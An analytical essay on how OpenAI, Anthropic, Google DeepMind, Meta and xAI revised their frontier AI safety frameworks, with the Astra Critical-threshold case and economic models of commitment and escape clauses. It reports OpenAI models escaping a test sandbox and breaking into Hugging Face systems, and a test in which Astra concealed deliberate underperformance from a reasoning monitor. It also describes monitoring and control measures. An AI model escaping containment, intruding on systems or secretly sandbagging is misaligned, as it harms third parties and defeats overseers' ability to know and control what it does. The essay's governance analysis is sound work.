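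OpenAI did change how it has to show that safeguards work. Under the beta version, staff would rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI later called this approach flawed. The criticism is reasonable, because a model that refuses every test question looks harmless even if a user could get round the refusals in an afternoon. Under version 2, staff must list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and report how well those safeguards hold up. This should produce better evidence, but the process no longer ends in a rating that could forbid a release, and OpenAI's leadership decides what counts as sufficient protection.

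In June 2025, two months after the rewrite, OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company had replaced its release rule shortly before the rule would have mattered. We cannot infer the motive from the timing alone, as with Anthropic's changes in the spring of 2025.

### The risks that OpenAI dropped and added

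OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for before release. The beta version of its Preparedness Framework had a Critical level for models that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) instead assigns persuasion to the company's rules on model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also adopted five criteria for the risks it would track, one of which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion did not fit the criteria, but OpenAI introduced them in the same document that dropped the category, so they are weak evidence that it had to be dropped.

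Outside experts disagreed about OpenAI's decision to downgrade persuasion as a risk. An AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than weapons, so usage rules were a reasonable way to handle it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade the risk while models were becoming more persuasive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was also unconvinced by the company's argument. He reported that OpenAI's own model o3, when prompted to evaluate the argument, rated it coherent but strategically unconvincing and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research topic.

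A less noticed change concerned models that can survive and copy themselves without human help. Under the beta version, such a model would have been Critical, and OpenAI could not have developed it further without reducing the risk. Version 2 moved this ability to a list of "research categories", which carry only potential responses. The response listed for a model that can replicate itself is to make replication a tracked category, so OpenAI would start writing the rule after the event that the old rule was meant to govern. OpenAI's reason for the move was that the threat was not yet understood well enough for strict rules. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the same list because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and it could not study the risk properly outside a classified setting.

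Other changes tightened the framework. OpenAI specified the security controls required for a model rated High, and required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that no other category triggered such safeguards. OpenAI also began research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and widened the definition of Critical in cybersecurity. In the beta version, a model qualified if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Since 2025, a model has qualified if it can do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under both versions, a model can also qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

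The procedures became looser. The beta version called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled during training, but Version 2 has no such trigger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update at all but complained that the company no longer required tests of fine-tuned models and was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI's list of twelve key changes includes the end of yearly safety drills but omits the change Adler objected to.

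OpenAI's leadership also kept control of exceptions. Version 2 lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without such safeguards, and OpenAI named no separate approver for that decision. The board receives less information automatically. The beta version promised it a monthly report and documents without the board having to ask, whereas version 2 gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand more.

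### A second framework for regulators

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI added a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

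In some respects, the legal document OpenAI wrote for regulators goes further than its voluntary framework. Its definition of severe harm starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its own framework thirteen months earlier. But OpenAI described its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still preferred to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand.

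OpenAI explicitly promises to stop development only in its Preparedness Framework, the document it wrote on its own initiative and can rewrite most freely. The top tier for cyberattacks in its Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same words as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, but includes no instruction to halt. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve further development where the risk is acceptable.

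OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company's Irish subsidiary see any important change "for oversight", but the document does not require their approval. OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of the change, so the explanation can come up to a month after the new rule takes effect.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

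In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI suspended research in which its strongest models could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release.

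On the night of August 6, after several days of tests on Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it said so publicly the next day. It is debatable whether its framework then required a halt. The instruction to halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not found that Astra had. A separate passage requires extra safeguards during the development of any model that has reached the threshold or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. On a narrow reading, then, OpenAI had to add safeguards but did not have to halt. But ten weeks earlier, in the Frontier Governance Framework, the company had described treating models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. If it followed that practice for Astra, the requirement to halt applied immediately.

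OpenAI introduced stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. It paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet them and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra was under way under the new controls. A significant number of other tasks remained on hold, as did the largest reinforcement-learning run the company had planned. OpenAI had extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Automated detectors examined the model's internal activity and passed anything suspicious to more powerful systems, which could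 alert staff. Staff were expected to stop the work if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind was false. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

The framework caused only part of the slowdown. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI said it was also responding to rapid progress in its research. The clearest effects of the threshold were the tougher requirements for work on Astra and the wider monitoring. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have slowed if Astra had looked equally dangerous but no model had broken into another company's systems a few weeks before.

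OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. On September 1, it announced that Astra had met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release on September 3, which was 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company had restricted the strongest cyber functions, and according to OpenAI's own announcement, only a group of testers had access to them at first.

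### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

OpenAI could have avoided the rule by rating Astra only High, but it chose the stricter rating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could have cited that result to justify the lower rating. But OpenAI's own staff had seen more successful attacks. Working without expert guidance, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The wider definition from 2025 may have contributed to the stricter rating, because exploiting flaws in "many"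 systems is easier to demonstrate than doing so in all software.

OpenAI does not seem to have changed the text before the release, either, since its September 1 announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. But the company applied the text loosely. It stopped only the work that fell short of its new controls, which is less than "halt further development" ordinarily means. None of its three announcements between August 7 and September 1 includes the instruction to halt. In the last, OpenAI described the Critical level as one that "requires stronger safeguards during development and before release".

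The wording allowed this, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards. Read literally, that requires the company to write a standard, but not to publish it or get anyone outside to agree that it is adequate. OpenAI had begun defining stricter requirements for its research soon after the breach in July. It could argue that these were the missing standard, or that it had specified one by the time it made its formal finding on September 1, so no full halt was ever due. Either argument would be plausible, and nobody outside the company had the authority to reject it.

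A complete halt might have been a mistake anyway, because it would have stopped research into making Astra safer. OpenAI was moving that research to the new environments ahead of other work. The beta version had explicitly allowed "safety-enhancing development" to continue on a Critical model, but OpenAI left that exception out of the 2025 instruction, so anyone reading the instruction sensibly in August 2026 had to add it back.

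The case suggests that a developer may not need to revise a vague pledge, because it can decide what the pledge means. This point extends the theory of commitment and does not come from OpenAI or its critics. Reinterpreting a pledge is even easier than revising it unilaterally, since it leaves no new text to compare with the old. A counterparty with the right to refuse amendments could not have used that right here, because there was no amendment.

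OpenAI's leadership also used judgment in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. It relied on an internal report, of which the public has a summary. The system card contains some reassuring evidence. In a test with decoy targets, modeled on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But Astra was better at hiding deliberate errors. When testers told both models to do badly on a set of questions and conceal it, a monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors and fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform in secret, though it had no sign that Astra was doing this on its own initiative. The finding matters for every threshold in the framework because OpenAI relies on test results to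 learn what a model can do.

Most outside comment was about the slowdown, not the wording of the rule. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for future cases. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was genuine and said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

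Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had mostly written in 2023. OpenAI had expected to make such an update before any model became Critical, but did not. The delay reflects poorly on its planning, but it gave outsiders a chance to see the old rule in use. If OpenAI had finished on schedule, Astra might have been assessed under a rule written with that model in mind.

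On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its safeguards from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, says the safeguards include training models without an internet connection and being able to stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are more concrete than most of the Preparedness Framework, but describing current practice does not commit OpenAI to continuing it.

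The beta version of OpenAI's framework gave much of the testing and reporting to a dedicated Preparedness team. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds called critical capability levels. In version 2, from February 2025, the company recommended a security level for each threshold and set out a procedure for judging safeguards before release. It also wrote that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

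Version 3 followed in September 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its thresholds to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and described in more detail how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Sharpening thresholds can also loosen a framework, because a narrower threshold may leave out models that the old one would have caught. Google DeepMind said it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, which limits the harm if the threshold is too narrow. Other parts of the update were clearly stricter. The company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, and extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

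Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 17, 2026, added "tracked capability levels" alongside the critical ones in some areas. The company announced the change in a note on the web page for the September update, where few people were likely to see it.

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, in February 2025. Under the framework, Meta must stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk level if it cannot reduce the risk, and it must not release a model at the high level. The critical threshold is narrow because a model meets it only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This excludes a model that adds little to what people can already do with a rival's model. Two months later, OpenAI credited Meta's framework as a partial source for its own five criteria.

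xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft in the same month, for future models that it was not yet developing. It promised a revised policy within three months, missed that deadline, and published one in August 2025. The new policy is stricter than the draft in that it applies to models xAI actually deploys. Some of its limits are numerical, which makes them easy to check but not necessarily demanding. To address the risk of losing control of a model, for example, xAI said it would deploy a model only if it lied less than half of the time on a test of honesty called MASK.

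### Whether others followed Anthropic

None of these later changes copied Anthropic's February 2026 decision to withdraw a pause commitment. Google DeepMind added a new kind of level in April, and in May OpenAI reaffirmed a framework that still contained the instruction to halt. In August, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to have switched positions. Anthropic said its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and a few days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its work.

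By the spring of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each made some of their safeguards or thresholds depend on what other developers did, so they had less to copy from version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Despite its early warning about competitors, Anthropic had made a simpler and stricter promise than theirs, and version 3.0 brought it closer to the rest of the industry.

The table lists the main changes, including Anthropic's for comparison. "Distance" is how close the developer's models were to the threshold that the change affected.

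| Developer and date | Change | Direction | Distance | Reason given | Notice given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Judges safeguards directly instead of rating the protected model | Mixed: better evidence, no fixed limit | Models approached High in biology two months later | The old method was flawed | Text and change log on the day |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion; moves self-replication and nuclear risks to research | Looser | Unclear | These risks did not meet its new criteria | Same |
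| OpenAI, April 2025 | Widens the Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Stricter | Sixteen months before the Astra warning | None specific to this change | Text on the day; not itemized in the change log |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Adds the Frontier Governance Framework | Stricter on the harms covered; no explicit halt | Ten weeks before the Astra warning | New legal requirements | Text on the day |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Tightens controls on Astra and plans a rewrite of its framework | Stricter in practice; direction of the rewrite unknown | At the threshold | The old text dates mostly from 2023 | Announced the rewrite in advance |
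| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds manipulation and internal use; sharpens its thresholds | Mostly stricter | Unclear | To focus on the most serious threats | Public announcement |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Adds tracked capability levels | Probably stricter | Unclear | Unclear | Note on an existing web page |
| Meta, February 2025 | Publishes its first framework | New rules | Unclear | To manage catastrophic risks | Text on the day |
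| xAI, August 2025 | Replaces a draft with a policy for deployed models | Stricter | Unclear | The draft had promised a revision | Three months later than promised |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Withdraws its pause commitment | Looser | Close to its lower threshold for AI research | One developer pausing alone could make the world less safe | Text and reasons on the day |

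## When changing a pledge is justified

A developer that could never depart from a pledge's wording would have to follow its drafting mistakes, such as the missing exception for safety research in OpenAI's instruction to halt. Every pledge about future AI carries some of this risk, because the people who write it know less than the people who later apply it. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of the RSP, calls rigid commitments double-edged for this reason in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They make it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who wrote them foresaw the future well, but harder to do the right thing if they didn't.

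A pledge that a developer can rewrite at will avoids this problem but doesn't constrain the developer. A good pledge therefore has to leave some freedom to change it, and the difficulty is deciding how much and in what circumstances.

### How much freedom to leave

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who plans to save but expects two things to happen first. The person will learn something about how much spending is really needed, and will also be tempted to spend too much. In advance, the person values a division of the money as

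θU(c) + W(k)

and when the time comes, as

θU(c) + βW(k)

Here c is spending now, k is what remains for later, and U and W measure how much good each does. θ is how urgent the spending is, which the person learns only when the time comes. β is at most 1, and the lower it is, the stronger the temptation to spend now. Nobody else can observe θ. If an outsider could verify it, the person could sign a contract that fixed the right amount of spending for every value of θ, and temptation would do no harm.

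The model is about household savings, but it can also describe a developer dividing 100 units of computing power between products (c) and safety work (k). Suppose U and W are logarithms, and θ is 0.5 in a calm year and 1.5 in an urgent one, with both kinds of year equally likely.

| | Calm year | Urgent year |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants in advance | 33 for products, 67 for safety | 60 for products, 40 for safety |
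| What it chooses if free, β = 0.6 | 45 and 55 | 71 and 29 |
| What it chooses if free, β = 0.3 | 62.5 and 37.5 | 83 and 17 |

If β is 0.6, the developer can get what it wants by allowing itself only the two divisions in the top row. In a calm year it would like to spend 45 units on products, but it slightly prefers 33 to 60, so it chooses 33. If β is 0.3, it would call every year urgent and take 60, so the best rule is a fixed 50–50 split regardless of what the developer later learns. In general, Amador and colleagues find that the best rule allows less freedom when temptation is stronger and more when circumstances could vary more widely.

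AI developers face both conditions in an extreme form. They know little about the models they will have in two years, which is a reason for freedom, but they could lose a great deal by pausing, which is a reason for strict rules. The theory therefore does not settle whether safety pledges should be rigid or loose.

When θ, the urgency of the need to spend, can take many values, the best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, and everyone whose need is urgent enough saves exactly that minimum. Without it, the people with the most urgent needs would spend more than their own plan would allow at any level of need, so stopping them sacrifices no useful freedom. For suitable distributions of θ, the minimum is the only rule needed. Amador and colleagues suggest that caps on government spending could work on the same principle.

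For AI, this favors setting a minimum level of safeguards that developers cannot lower by claiming urgency, and leaving them discretion above it. Version 3.0 of the RSP roughly fits this description, since Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do and left itself more freedom over stronger ones. However, Anthropic's board can lower this minimum, which nobody can do in the theoretical model.

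An escape clause gives a developer more freedom when the developer reports the most extreme circumstances. Such a clause can still be reasonable if outsiders can verify the emergency, so that the developer cannot invent one, or if using the clause hurts the developer enough that inventing an emergency is not worthwhile.

### A clause that hurts to use

The harm to the developer need not benefit anyone else, in which case economists call it money-burning. Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, showed that money-burning can be part of the best rule when only two states are possible, contrary to what Amador and colleagues had concluded. They also showed that, even with a continuous range of states, the best rule may impose the loss on the person with the most urgent need.

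Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) applies a similar idea to central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the power to overrule the banker at a cost. It would use that power only if

L > F

where L is what the government would lose by letting the banker's decision stand, and F is the cost of overruling it. Lohmann concludes that F should be neither zero nor infinite. If it were zero, the government would interfere all the time and people would expect high inflation. If it were infinite, nobody could adjust the policy to a severe shock.

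The same condition applies to a pause commitment with an escape clause. Suppose the public gains 10 from a pause. The developer normally loses 6, but in one case out of four it loses 30 because a reckless competitor would take the lead. The table shows the combined gain or loss to the developer and the public, compared with no pause.

| | Ordinary case | Emergency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can suspend the pledge | +4 | −20 | −2 |
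| The developer can drop it freely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The developer loses 8 by using an escape clause | +4 | −8 | +1 |

The costly clause does best because the developer uses it only in an emergency. At a cost below 6, the developer would use it every time, and at a cost above 12, having no pledge would be better. The clause also has to be for rare events. If emergencies made up more than a third of cases, a clause that cost 8 would be worse than no pledge. (If the developer paid the 8 to the public as compensation, nothing would be wasted and the average would rise to 3.)

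In Lohmann's model, the government never incurs F, because the central banker foresees when the government would step in and gives way just enough to prevent it. Something similar could happen at an AI company, where staff who expect the board to scrap any rule that requires a pause have a reason to interpret the rule so that it never requires one. The written pledge would then survive only because it no longer had any effect.

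### Clauses about competitors

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the escape clause that METR suggested then. A developer could continue if other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing this, including intensive campaigning for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. Few chief executives would want to make that announcement, so the requirement strongly discouraged developers from using the clause.

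The companies wrote their own versions. GovAI quotes the clauses from the first two major versions of the RSP.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| RSP 2.0, 2024 | A competitor passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, and must then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government |
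| OpenAI, 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions |
| RSP 3.0, 2026 | Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Anthropic must delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
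| RSP 3.0, 2026 | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| RSP 3.0, 2026 | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

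Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's policy had always allowed for competitors that did not make similar commitments. That is true of version 2.0, but version 1.0 was stricter, and a competitor that was merely less careful than Anthropic would hardly have counted as an emergency under its terms. Anthropic made the exception much easier to use in October 2024, sixteen months before it withdrew the pause commitment.

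OpenAI attached the most conditions. Before adjusting its requirements, it would rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than its competitor's. Having to acknowledge an adjustment publicly gives OpenAI some reason not to use the clause, and outsiders can observe a competitor's release. But a minimum based on a competitor's safeguards falls whenever the competitor weakens them. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

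Version 3.0 has separate rules for cases in which Anthropic considers industry-wide risk high but wants to go ahead, partly because its own models add little to that risk. Its Risk Report must then compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Together with the required approval from the board and the LTBT, this is the nearest thing in the new policy to a penalty for using an escape clause. Admitting that it is going ahead despite high risk could be awkward, but Anthropic would no longer have to describe the decision as an exception to a promise to stop.

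### From strict by default to loose by default

GovAI points out that the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts with less demanding safeguards and must adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The next table compares the rules for a highly capable model whose safeguards are not ready.

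| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | RSP 2.0 to 2.2 | RSP 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a comparable model | Pause | Delay |
| All those with comparable models have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until it matches them |
| One is passing the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May continue | May continue |
| It cannot tell | Pause | May continue |

The two policies differ mainly in the last row, where Anthropic lacks evidence. This difference matters because developers keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it would often lack the information to know whether one of its scenarios applied. Uncertainty about competitors was a reason to keep the safeguards under the old policy, but under the new one it releases Anthropic from any duty to wait.

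The starting point also matters when several companies have the same policy. Suppose two developers each promise to be strict unless they see evidence that the other is careless. If neither sees any, both stay strict. If they instead promise to be strict only after seeing strong evidence that the other is strict, both may wait indefinitely for the other to go first, even though each is willing to match the other.

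Karnofsky accepts that the new commitments are limited and sees them mainly as a signal of Anthropic's intentions. He argues that a promise to pause without evidence about competitors could force the company into a major sacrifice that nobody thinks would help. He expects that if Anthropic became confident it could prevent catastrophic harm from misaligned models, it would say so publicly and offer to share private evidence. This could end the waiting, but only if somebody obtains such evidence and competitors believe it.

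### The case for withdrawing the pause commitment

Anthropic mainly made a collective-action argument, that if careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace. Karnofsky goes further. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity, and that it would help them recruit staff and raise money. So he does not think the industry is in a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would prefer that all of them slow down but each keeps going for fear of the others. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts that any one company could slow down without regulation.

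A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts it would, because a developer can be in a "grey zone" where it can no longer show that a risk is low but can't yet convince others that it is high. Anthropic was still in this zone with biological weapons nine months after it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Karnofsky thinks that if it had paused then, most people would have concluded that it was crying wolf.

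Karnofsky also describes how the old policy affected decisions inside Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, perhaps for years, because it had no realistic way of protecting the model from state-backed hackers in time. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But the company that reports on its models also bears the consequences of the report, which is the difficulty with private information that Amador and colleagues describe.

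Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment until a competitor triggered the escape clause. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to withdraw the promise openly and early, for two reasons. If Anthropic had kept it, staff would have had to work toward the achievable goals in the new Roadmap while the official policy demanded something else. And if Anthropic had invoked the clause when it was unclear whether its conditions had been met, and nobody had reacted, other developers would have learned that they could abandon such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

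Karnofsky's argument about incentives is strong, because a company will find it hard to run a test impartially when the result could shut down its main business. His argument about competitors depends on his prediction that no leading developer would slow down significantly and unilaterally because of a policy like the RSP. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra six months later was too short, and owed too much to the Hugging Face breach, to refute that prediction, but it suggests that a written threshold can contribute to such a decision. Anthropic's delay in November was voluntary, which fits his view that a company will pause when it thinks pausing is sensible.

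### The critics' case

Most of the prominent critics did not want Anthropic to stop simply because it had promised to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he objected to how the company had described it. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound them to the mast. He wrote that some also said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers, and that none of them described the policy as depending on other companies adopting a similar one.

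Habryka thinks a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. He compares such a company to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses a clause deep in its privacy policy to rewrite the promise and share them. The website would have complied with its policy, but users could fairly complain that it had broken its word.

His main example was a set of older comments by Evan Hubinger, who heads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work and who posts in a personal capacity. Hubinger disclosed in *RSPs are pauses done right* that he had helped draft the first RSP. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read the policy.

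Hubinger now answers that he was correcting a claim about what the policy said. The policy did set out conditions for a pause, and he had not claimed that Anthropic would never change them. He adds that he always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation. He now considers that extremely unlikely, so he thinks people should put less faith in that approach and that version 3.0 is right to rely on transparency instead.

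This is a fair reading of his literal words, but the critic had asked when Anthropic would "actually" pause, and that depended on whether its leaders would keep the rule. Other employees concede more. Drake Thomas thinks Habryka took Hubinger's remarks out of context, but says that the text of version 1.0 and many staff statements made the commitments seem much firmer than they were. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself in the criticism. Karnofsky also holds Anthropic responsible for the impression, though he has seen few specifics about who promised what or who relied on it. So there is good evidence that staff oversold the policy, even without the disputed quotation, but it is much less clear how many people made important decisions as a result.

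Another commenter, aysja, rejected the idea that the change was a natural development of a living document, because people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, not to remove the if-then structure that made many of them support the policy. aysja thought the pressure Karnofsky described showed that Anthropic might be unfit to govern itself, and that the company had responded by removing the consequences of an honest answer. aysja also argued that developers have more reason for caution when nobody can measure a risk well.

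Karnofsky replied that he had always expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, and that feeling pressure to avoid an unwelcome conclusion is not in itself a failure of governance. Both he and aysja have a point, because removing the penalty for declaring a threshold crossed should make the declarations more honest, but it also makes them less useful for stopping anything. Anthropic might have reduced the pressure by keeping the consequences but letting an outsider decide whether a threshold had been crossed. That would have been hard in early 2026, when, by the company's account, no well-established organizations reviewed such reports.

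One unnamed commenter argued from time inconsistency, saying that everyone had known from the start that pausing would look unattractive in the middle of a race, and that the commitment was meant to prevent the race from getting that far. The commenter compared it to nuclear deterrence: retaliating after an attack may help nobody, but a believable promise to retaliate can prevent the attack. The comparison is only partly convincing, because retaliation harms the attacker, whereas a pause gives a competitor the lead. Anthropic's promise could have influenced other companies by setting an example or prompting regulation, but not by threatening them.

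Critics also objected that Anthropic treated the lack of political will as a fact beyond its control. I.M.J. McInnis argued that if competition was forcing the company to give up measures it considered important for human survival, its chief executive should say so loudly and call for a coordinated pause. GovAI argued more mildly that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own argument called for. Amodei's proposals for legislation in November 2026 partly answer these criticisms, though they came nine months after the company dropped its promise.

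### Whether Anthropic had a better option

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund at first viewed version 3.0 rather negatively but came to favor it more. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and pause, which in its view would have meant falling behind and losing its ability to do safety research. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer other measures. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment nobody will follow.

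This would be persuasive if those had been the only choices. But version 3.0 also lets Anthropic justify going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, so the temptation to understate the added risk remains. Requiring approval from the board and the LTBT gives some protection, but Anthropic could have added that requirement to the old escape clause. It could also have kept the strict starting point and replaced only the security requirements it thought impossible. Williams and Freund suggest further promises Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

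In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, but that since it was not going to keep them, it was right to say so in advance. In his view, Anthropic now has intentions rather than commitments, and its staff should stop using the word "commitments". He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The delay Anthropic announced in November could become a test of his view.

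Mowshowitz seems right to separate whether a change is wise from whether the company has been honest. A change can be wise even if the company misled people about how firm the old rule was. The tests below address the narrower question of whether outsiders should believe that a developer is correcting a mistake rather than escaping a burden.

### Four tests for a revision

These tests follow from the theory, and none of the participants in the dispute proposed them as a set.

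- Did the developer name the relevant contingency in advance? A developer that uses a clause it published earlier has less room to invent an excuse.
- Did it make the change before the threshold was near? An early change is more likely to be a correction.
- Did it loosen only the term that was about to bind? Someone correcting a policy will usually find mistakes in both directions.
- Did it give something of value in return? A counterparty with a veto would have demanded this.

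| | RSP 2.2, May 2025 | RSP 3.0, February 2026 | OpenAI's revision, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency named in advance | No | Partly | No |
| Threshold still distant | No | Unclear | No for biology, yes for Critical cyber capabilities |
| Changes beyond the term about to bind | No | Yes | Yes |
| Something given in return | No | Yes, but of uncertain value | Partly |

Version 2.2 of the RSP does badly on every test. Anthropic exempted more insiders from the security standard just before activating it, changed nothing else of substance, and offered nothing in exchange. It justified the change by its view of the threat, which was unrelated to the competitors named in its escape clause.

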